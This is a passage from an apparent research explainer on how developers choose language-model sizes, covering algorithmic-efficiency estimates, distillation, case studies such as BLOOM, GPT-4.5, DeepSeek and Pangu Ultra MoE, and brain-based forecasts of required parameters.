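The table lists each estimate and its effect on model size, assuming the gain reduces parameters and data equally. The ranges are not strictly comparable because some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgments.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range | Size for the same quality a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 methods | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | 80% |
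| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times | not given | 69% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 41% |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgment, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 32% |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level of ability | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (forecast) | 25% to 13% |

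The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower ones cover only pre-training, and the small experiments miss gains that appear only at larger scale. The higher ones use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, targeted data and, in MIRI's case, distillation. A developer that tunes a model for a benchmark can appear to have found a large multiplier that disappears on other tasks.

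The statistical estimates are also fragile. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argues that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Comparisons between individual models can also be very misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the compute for similar performance. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year.

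Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they count different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10-fold, or around 30% a year. It suggests that Amodei's estimate of about 4-fold a year may count some progress twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, utilisation drops, and engineers work to restore it. Counting both the new chips and the restored utilisation as gains credits the same compute to both hardware and algorithms.

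The post tests its view on nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning methods (5 times), engineering (2.5 times) and better data (8 times). The breakdown is a guess, but it shows that very large savings don't require very large improvements in the learning method.

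A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that DeepMind's Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two later model families but matched them on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. None of these models used distillation, and Gopher used Kaplan's less efficient split between model size and data. The published description of Gopher doesn't obviously explain the difference. Developers may therefore have efficiency gains that outsiders can't identify, which is a problem for any estimate that assumes everyone uses the same methods.

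The evidence supports a gain of several times a year for benchmark performance, with most of the uncertainty on the high side. It gives much weaker support for any particular rate at which models can shrink, because hardly any of these studies measure parameters separately from data.

### Ability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) estimates how quickly the model size needed for a given score is falling. It defines a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. It found that the highest density among open models had doubled about every three months, so the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 16 each year.

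This decline is much faster than the compute estimates suggest. If gains saved parameters and data equally, a 16-fold fall in size would require a compute multiplier of 256 a year, which is higher than even MIRI's estimate. If all the gains went into saving parameters, a multiplier of 16 would be enough, but Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that better use of parameters accounted for the smaller part of progress.

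A more likely explanation is that density also captures things other than better algorithms. It doesn't account for training compute, so overtraining raises it. In the example from Sardana and colleagues, the overtrained model with 7 billion parameters has nearly twice the density of the 13-billion-parameter model it matches, although the method is the same. Distillation and benchmark tuning raise density too. Density is still useful for estimating how good a model can be if it has to fit on a phone or a single chip. But the trend doesn't imply that a frontier model could have been 16 times smaller if its developer had waited a year.

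### Small models taught by large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the single token that came next in a document.

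DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of 30 to 40 times if only the student's training is counted, but the student needs the teacher, and training both took about 103% of the compute that BERT took alone. Distillation saves compute only if the developer would have trained the teacher anyway or can use it to teach many students.

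Distillation makes small models poor evidence of how large a model must be to have an ability. DistilBERT has 60% of BERT's parameters and holds most of what BERT learned, but because BERT was used to train it, it doesn't show that a network of that size would have learned as much from ordinary text alone. Epoch AI adds that distillation moves existing abilities into cheaper models without raising the highest ability that a given budget can reach.

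Leading companies probably use distillation in their main products. Erdil thinks that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both distilled from larger models, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. The companies have confirmed none of this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. When the best models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too.

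A developer that plans to distil a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student" has a reason to train a teacher larger than it could afford to serve. The hardware limits on serving then apply mainly to the student, so the size of the model on sale may be a poor guide to how large a model the developer has trained.

### Smaller models or stronger ones?

Amodei thinks companies put their efficiency gains into stronger models. He writes that a more intelligent system is so valuable that these gains lead companies to spend more on training, "limited only by the company's financial resources." The growth of training budgets, which Epoch AI puts at 5 times a year since 2020, fits this view. Budgets would have shrunk if companies had used better methods to reach the same quality with less compute.

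With balanced gains and a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, a fivefold annual increase in the budget makes the best model about 2.2 times larger each year, whatever the value of m. If a company held quality constant, a threefold annual gain from better algorithms would let it shrink the model by 42% a year. Companies do both, in different products. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) notes that leading American companies constantly improve performance within fixed budgets, and that this produces smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

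For about a year and a half, OpenAI seems to have made its flagship models much stronger without changing their size. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them entirely through post-training and more reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth about 10 times the pre-training compute, although they cost much more to run. OpenAI hasn't confirmed SemiAnalysis' account. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed problems with its pre-training, so OpenAI may have kept the size constant as much because of technical problems as by choice.

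Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 suggests that the largest companies have since returned to bigger models. If so, better methods did not remove their reasons for using more parameters.

### The compute needed to find better algorithms

A developer has to test an idea before using it in an expensive run, and small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Patel and Han may have found an example. The model recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's at budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP, though noise in the benchmark could explain the reversal.

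The opposite mistake, discarding a method whose value grows with scale, is harder to notice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a developer with few chips may do this because the method may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Epoch AI gives reasoning training as a likely example. It would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, but it became very important for models of GPT-4's scale and above.

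This helps explain why OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax all spent far more research compute on experiments and other work than on final training runs. It also means developers can't simply substitute better algorithms for chips. A company with a small cluster can adopt published methods, but some will give it only a fraction of the gain they give a larger company.

Improvements in data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. A developer can also compare two text datasets by training many small models. But if Patel and Han are right that filtering helps small models most, those comparisons will overstate how much the better dataset helps a large model.

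## How did particular developers arrive at their sizes?

Developers of the largest closed models seldom explain how they chose a size, and most no longer publish the size. Open projects have published more. The fullest account is of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, whose developers wrote a paper on how to use a fixed amount of chip time.

### BLOOM

BigScience, an open research collaboration, built the BLOOM model. It started the project after GENCI, a French public body, awarded a grant of time on its Jean Zay supercomputer, according to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues in *BLOOM* (2022). BigScience wanted a model that anyone could download and that worked in many languages. BLOOM's training text covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

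The sizing went as follows, as told by Le Scao, Wang and colleagues in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022):

1. The grant gave the team 52 servers for 18 weeks, each with eight A100 chips. The team kept four servers as spares, which left 384 chips, or 1,161,216 chip-hours.
2. The team expected each chip to deliver 100 trillion useful FLOP per second, about a third of its peak speed. This came to 4,838 petaFLOP-days. (One petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)
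3. To allow for breakdowns and a slow start, the team rounded the budget down to 4,500 petaFLOP-days, or 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That was 23% more than GPT-3's budget.
4. A scaling law fitted to the team's own small English-language models recommended 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens.
5. The team wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that the rarer languages would have enough text. On the same budget, this meant a model of roughly 160 to 200 billion parameters.
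6. The team timed 20 designs on the cluster and chose one with 176 billion parameters.

The second step counts only useful operations. The chips would really perform about 150 trillion operations per second, but some of these are repeats. To save memory, the training software discards some intermediate results and calculates them again later. Scaling laws exclude this repeated work, so a team that used the higher rate would overstate its budget by half.

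The team made its final choice largely on how fast the designs ran on the chips. The three best designs had 176 to 178 billion parameters. One ran slightly faster than the others, but the team rejected it because its attention components were far larger than those in any published model. Of the other two, the team chose the one with 70 layers over the one with 82 because it ran 3% faster and would answer users with less delay. An earlier study of the best ratio of depth to width had recommended about 80 layers for a model of this size.

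The scaling law in step 4 closely matched that of Kaplan and colleagues and had the same fault, because the team hadn't adjusted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The Chinchilla results, which Hoffmann and colleagues published at about the same time, implied a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens for BLOOM's budget. Le Scao and colleagues wrote that they would have struggled to do this even with hindsight, because they didn't have that much good multilingual text.

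The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what the choice cost. The table applies it to the full 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss above the minimum E | Equivalent budget at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience's scaling law | 392 billion | 165 billion | 0.208 | 30% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 368 billion | 0.181 | 66% |
| Refitted Chinchilla formula | 59 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.168 | 100% |

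On these figures, BLOOM's design wasted about a third of its budget, and the size the scaling law recommended would have wasted more than two thirds. The team had asked for more tokens to help with the rarer languages, and adding them also corrected most of the scaling law's error. These fractions are approximate because the constants come from different text.

The team also had some evidence about how large a multilingual model needs to be. It trained models of 0.3 to 6 billion parameters on more than 300 billion tokens in many languages. In the models with under a billion parameters, the loss on Malayalam, Odia and Telugu rose towards the end of training, while the largest model kept improving in every language. Le Scao and colleagues concluded that the small models lacked the capacity for so many languages. This finding comes close to setting a minimum size for a multilingual model, but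 that size is far below 176 billion parameters, and the team didn't use it to set the final size.

Another of the team's tests shows that parameter count is a poor guide to a model's performance unless the training data is also considered. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on filtered web pages averaged 47.1% across 27 English-language tasks, while an OpenAI model that the team believed to have 6.7 billion parameters averaged 49.3%. The team blamed the lower score on the quality of its English training text.

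### GPT-4.5 and the tenfold step

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest chat model so far, but OpenAI hasn't published the number of parameters. Members of the team did discuss the planning in a recorded conversation.

As with BLOOM, the GPT-4.5 team planned the model around a computer. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording, quotes a team member on how the project began about two years earlier: "we kind of knew that we had a big new cluster coming online." The team then spent about a year preparing for the run. Over the last six to nine months, the researchers and the engineers who ran the cluster settled the model's design together to suit the hardware.

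Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who annotated the same recording, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster." OpenAI had to train the model across several, "aiming for another 10x jump."

The factor of ten followed from a naming convention. According to the recording, OpenAI treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase, so half a number is a tenfold increase (√100). Mark Chen described the same approach to a technology journalist in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025). He said that OpenAI could predict the gains from combining ten times the compute with more efficient methods, and that the new model's results matched what it expected of a "4.5".

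Neither account makes clear what OpenAI multiplied by ten. Chen counted efficiency gains as well as compute, while Deciphr AI's summary describes the goal as a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. OpenAI almost certainly did not multiply the number of parameters by ten, because under the Chinchilla rule a model trained with ten times the compute should have only 3.2 times as many parameters.

Outside estimates are consistent with a tenfold increase in compute. At 40% utilisation, the middle values of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the training run give about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 12 times the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The low ends of both ranges give a factor of 6, and the high ends give a factor of 27. Epoch AI assumed that the chips were at a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and judged its size partly from satellite images. The estimate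 could be too low if some of the clusters that Tootoonchian mentioned were elsewhere.

Even an accurate estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute would leave its size uncertain. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a dense model of about 1.5 trillion parameters. With 8x sparsity and 120 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 600 billion active parameters and 4.8 trillion in total.

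The run also tested how well the engineers could use their chips. According to the recording, the tracker that predicted the finishing date early on put it about two years away. The team fixed faults and improved the software during the run, and the predicted date moved to something practical. Tootoonchian said that keeping the system running was at the edge of what the engineers could manage, and that another tenfold step would need hardware and software that tolerate more failures. A team member said that a shortage of compute had held research back up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 the shortage was partly of data.

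GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. Lockwood lists its price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which is 15 and 10 times the price of the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. Willison reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that OpenAI described the model as "very large and compute-intensive". OpenAI warned from the start that it might stop offering the model to developers. It was weighing the chips needed to run GPT-4.5 against those needed to build later models.

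People disagreed about the result because they used different measures. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was still getting the same returns from scale, and that users preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday requests. Willison cites notes by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found the improvements limited for a tenfold increase in training. Both can be right, because a model can reach the loss that its scaling law predicted and still seem only slightly better to its users.

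### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

By OpenAI's convention, GPT-5 should have taken about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably took less. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this outside estimate.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Reasoning training then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could replace a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The factor of ten is rough and varies by benchmark.

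This explains why OpenAI could make do with less compute, but the company could also have applied the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI didn't have time. In reasoning training, a model works through exercises, and with a larger model each experiment takes longer and uses more chips. The developer also has to create suitable exercises, and OpenAI may not have had enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore seems to have taken a smaller model and post-trained it as far as it could before the release in August 2025. SemiAnalysis's claim that the GPT-5 series uses the same base model as GPT-4o fits this account.

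OpenAI did not have fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and, based on projections made at the time, would spend $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI had chosen a size based on its chips alone, it would have trained a larger model. But it was short of time, and of the compute and exercises needed to test post-training on a large model. In such a case, the developer's resources still determine the model's size, but the number of chips is no longer the deciding factor.

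Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. One estimate is that the compute used for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the forecast requires a reliable figure for the model's compute.

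The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include some of the larger one's compute. Smaller models can also write training text for larger ones. GPT-4.5's training data included such text, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

### DeepSeek

Chinese developers have worked under a tighter limit on chips because American export rules restrict the sale of the most advanced ones to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

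DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips over 55 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training, compared with 30.84 million for the largest Llama 3 model.

These figures are consistent with one another, which makes them plausible but does not prove them, and some observers have doubted them. Running 2,048 chips for 55 days takes 2.7 million chip-hours. By the 6ND rule, the model needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips averaged about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. That is ordinary for a large run, and it was easier to reach because DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. The widely reported cost estimate of $5.6 million equals $2 per chip-hour and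 covers the training run, but not the experiments that came before it.

A dense model trained with the same compute, at 20 tokens per parameter, would have had about 165 billion parameters. DeepSeek's model had less than a quarter as many active parameters and was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. Its total parameter count was 18 times the number active for any one token. This fits Nesov's explanation that Chinese models are highly sparse because their developers are shorter of compute than of memory.

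DeepSeek kept the same size for DeepSeek-V3.2 a year later. Its report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), says that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and that DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training compute. Two successors, one larger and one smaller, followed in 2026 (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
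|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Sparsity | 18 | 22 | 33 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 6ND, in FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek got the knowledge it wanted from the larger model, V4-Pro. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, compared with 28.3% for V3.2 and 30.1% for V4-Flash. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the three models were much closer, at 64.5%, 60.5% and 57.4%. After post-training, and with the longest reasoning allowed, V4-Flash came within two or three points of V4-Pro on several science and coding tests but stayed far behind on factual recall, at 34.1% compared with 57.9%.

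DeepSeek attributes the gap in knowledge to the number of parameters. The comparison can't quite show this, because V4-Pro was also trained with nearly four times as much compute as V4-Flash. But it suggests that the size a developer needs depends heavily on the task, since V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, was nearly as good as V4-Pro for some purposes and much worse for others.

Of the developers discussed here, DeepSeek came closest to choosing a larger model to get a capability it wanted. The V3.2 report proposes using more compute to give the model more knowledge, but it doesn't specify how much knowledge or how many parameters that would take.

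Memory savings may partly explain why V4-Pro could be so large. DeepSeek stores most of the model's experts at 4 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 GB, only a fifth more than V3's 671 billion would at 8 bits. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is also a tenth of the size of V3.2's, and each new token takes 27% as much arithmetic, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. The hardware that runs the model can therefore hold more parameters and still have room for users' caches.

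DeepSeek reports that the loss repeatedly jumped during training at this size, which it traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Going back to an earlier state of the model helped only temporarily. DeepSeek stopped the jumps by capping the extreme values and having the router choose experts using slightly older parameters. The router change slowed training by about 20% while it was switched on. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either change works. A formula for the best model size doesn't account for the risk that a training run of that size will fail.

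Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has the same number of experts per layer as V4-Pro (384) and almost the same sparsity, but about two thirds as many total parameters. Kimi K3, with about 3 trillion parameters, is nearly twice as large as V4-Pro. It is hard to tell from these counts how Moonshot chose them.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra MoE model on its own Ascend chips, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company fitted the model to them. The team chose the total size first and explained it least. "Considering the computational workload," the report says, they expected a model of about 700 billion parameters. The closeness to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion may be a coincidence, though Huawei compares its model's performance with that of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model the same size as V3.

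The team then looked for the best shape of that size:

1. It trained models with about 20 billion total parameters to choose the layout of the experts. With the work per token held constant, 256 experts gave a clearly lower loss than 64 or 128, and 512 were only slightly better than 256.
2. It narrowed the possible combinations of depth, width and other settings to about 10,000.
3. It simulated each combination on Ascend 910B chips, including the arithmetic, the memory traffic and the messages between chips, and estimated how quickly each would train and answer.
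4. It chose the fastest overall, with 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 718 billion parameters.

The simulator made this search affordable, since training even a few models of this size would have cost far too much. Its predicted times were 10% to 11% too short in two checks against real runs. Huawei argues that an error in the same direction for every design hardly affects the ranking, but the checks covered only two designs.

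The team chose the model's final shape in large part to suit the chips. The Ascend chip multiplies tables of 16 by 16 numbers, so the team favoured dimensions that would still be divisible by 16 after the model was split across chips. The training system divided the model into 32 pieces with room for about two layers each, or 64 in all. The team chose 61 layers, which left just enough space for the extra components at the end of the model. In the simulator, this design performed nearly 15% better than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers, although it had only 8% fewer layers.

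Huawei's team narrowed its search with a rule from earlier research, which pairs a width of 7,680 with about 70 layers. The team chose a shallower model because it ran faster, as the BLOOM team had done three years before. Both developers accepted a shape that was slightly worse according to the theory so that they could do more training on the same chips.

Faster training greatly expanded what Huawei could attempt. At first, about 4,000 chips processed 610,000 tokens per second at 18.9% utilisation. After engineers improved the software, about 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second at 30%. Training on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on would take 281 days at the first speed and 117 days at the second. The extra chips and the higher utilisation contributed about equally to the speedup.

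The search compared designs by speed. Apart from the small experiments on experts, it did not test whether another total size would have given a lower loss on the same budget, so it does not show whether 700 billion parameters was the right starting point.

### xAI's parallel runs

Elon Musk, who leads the AI developer xAI, said in April 2026 that the company was training several models in parallel, ranging from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. Training several sizes at once hedges against an error in the scaling law, but only to a limited extent. If every model has the same sparsity and the same number of tokens per parameter, the largest needs 100 times as much compute as the smallest. Nearly all of the budget then goes to the largest run, and the small ones serve mainly as early tests or as cheaper products.

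A chief executive's statement about runs in progress is also weaker evidence than a report on a finished model, because the developer may stop a run, or use a large model only to train a smaller one and never release it.

### How reliable are published sizes?

The figures in this section come from sources of very different quality.

| Figure | Who gave it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM: 176 billion parameters, 1,161,216 chip-hours available | BigScience | Developer's report |
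| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | DeepSeek | Developer's report |
| Pangu Ultra MoE: 718 billion parameters, about 6,000 chips | Huawei | Developer's report |
| DeepSeek-V3: 2.788 million chip-hours | DeepSeek, through later reviews | Developer's figure, which some doubt |
| GPT-4.5: a tenfold step from GPT-4 | OpenAI staff, in talks and interviews | Developer's statement, without a FLOP or parameter count |
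| xAI: runs of 1 to 10 trillion parameters | Musk | Developer's statement about unfinished models |
| GPT-4.5: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5: less training compute than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5.5: about 9.7 trillion parameters | Li | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4: about 1.8 trillion parameters | Unconfirmed reports | Rumour |
| Claude models: various sizes | Musk | Competitor's unconfirmed claim |

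For open models, the parameter count is the most reliable figure, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters. Readers depend on the developer for the number of training tokens, the length of the run and the number of failed attempts before it. They can still check that the developer's figures agree with one another, as DeepSeek-V3's do.

A developer's stated reasons are harder to check than its figures. BigScience published its calculation, its code and notes from its weekly meetings, so readers can trace how it got from the grant to the final model size. Huawei's report describes the search in detail but covers the starting figure of 700 billion parameters in a single sentence.

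For closed models, the evidence about size is rarely direct. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 cover the number of chips and days of training, and converting them to a parameter count requires guesses about utilisation, sparsity and data. Li's method infers size from how many facts a model can recall, and Erdil's earlier estimates inferred it from speed and price. An estimate is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree on it. Further reports of the same figure add no evidence if they all trace back to one leak, which may be the case for GPT-4.

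Musk's figures for Anthropic's Claude models deserve the least weight. He runs a competitor, and Anthropic has not confirmed the figures. He may have heard accurate information from people in the industry, but outsiders cannot tell whether he did or was guessing.

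## Is there any theory of how large a model must be?

The developers of BLOOM, GPT-4.5 and Pangu Ultra MoE sized their models starting from the chips and time they had. Other researchers have tried to estimate how many parameters a model needs for a given ability. They have compared models with brains, measured how much information a parameter can hold, proved theorems about fitting data, and extended scaling trends until the predicted loss or test score reaches a human standard.

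### From the retina to 100 trillion parameters

The human brain is the only known system with the full range of human abilities, so several researchers have used its capacity as a target. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) began with the retina, a part of the nervous system that scientists understand unusually well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An earlier estimate, which Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled up by the number of neurons and gave 10¹³.

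These figures measure speed. To estimate memory, Moravec used the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, where most of the brain's memory seems to lie. He put the number at 100 trillion and assumed that each holds one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, which nobody has shown, a model matching the brain would have 100 trillion parameters.

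Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His preferred method estimates the arithmetic needed to imitate neurons and synapses, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, and used physics to calculate how much computation the brain's energy supply would allow. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

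By that estimate, a single H100 is nearly fast enough, since it peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second. But its 80 GB of memory is far too small, and it would take 1,250 H100s to hold Moravec's 100 terabytes. Carlsmith stresses that a computer also needs enough memory and the right software, which "may be very hard to create". He also says his methods do not find the minimum computing power needed, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

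### How a speed becomes a size

Carlsmith's work fed into Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train such a model, and for that she needed its size:

1. She takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain and multiplies it by ten, to allow for the weaknesses of 2020's model designs.
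2. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input.
3. A model working at human speed needs 0.1 to 10 such passes per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second, for example, and the fastest reactions take about a tenth of a second.
4. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second.
5. Dividing 10¹⁶ by these rates gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

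Cotra's central estimate is about 300 trillion parameters, slightly below the number of synapses her sources report. She expects developers to favour designs that do more arithmetic per parameter, because a smaller model needs less data.

The ratio in the second step is only a rough pattern among existing networks. A dense language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so at five tokens per second, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would correspond to 10¹⁵ parameters. In a mixture of experts, this figure counts only the active parameters, so at 30x sparsity the total could be 30 times higher.

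Cotra also considered other ways of estimating a requirement from biology, which she calls anchors. Epoch AI summarises them and gives the compute each implies, assuming 2020 methods. The "horizon" in three of them is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute, in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
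| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain speed, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

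The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the genome anchor implies roughly 400,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's central figure, but far more arithmetic per parameter.

### Does the brain's computation tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the computing power needed to build a capable AI falls as its builders' knowledge grows, and that biology can't be used to work out the requirement at any given level of knowledge. In his view, the brain is evidence only of how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike ours.

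Yudkowsky compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, since chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems compute.

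He also expects a well-designed AI to need less computation than a brain. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip could do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. Synapses are also noisy, and evolution has had little time to refine the abilities that set humans apart.

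One answer to the electricity comparison is that computation has predicted AI performance much better than electricity has. Performance has improved fairly steadily with training compute, while the power needed for a given amount of compute keeps changing as chips improve. If performance had followed watts just as closely, extrapolating from watts would make sense too.

Another answer, from Epoch AI, is that the compute for training one huge model can serve as a "soft upper bound", because a more efficient design would only lower the requirement. Yudkowsky's claim about efficiency is compatible with this. The disagreement is over whether a brain-sized network trained with familiar methods would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and expected a scaled-up GPT to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

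Five years later, Scott Alexander (2026) found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new approach had displaced deep learning. That counts against Yudkowsky's expectation, but developers have also added reasoning training and other methods, so nobody has tested the plain GPT design at that size. Alexander traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. With Epoch AI's figures as inputs, a later version of the forecasting model puts human-level AI at around 2030 instead of the 2040s.

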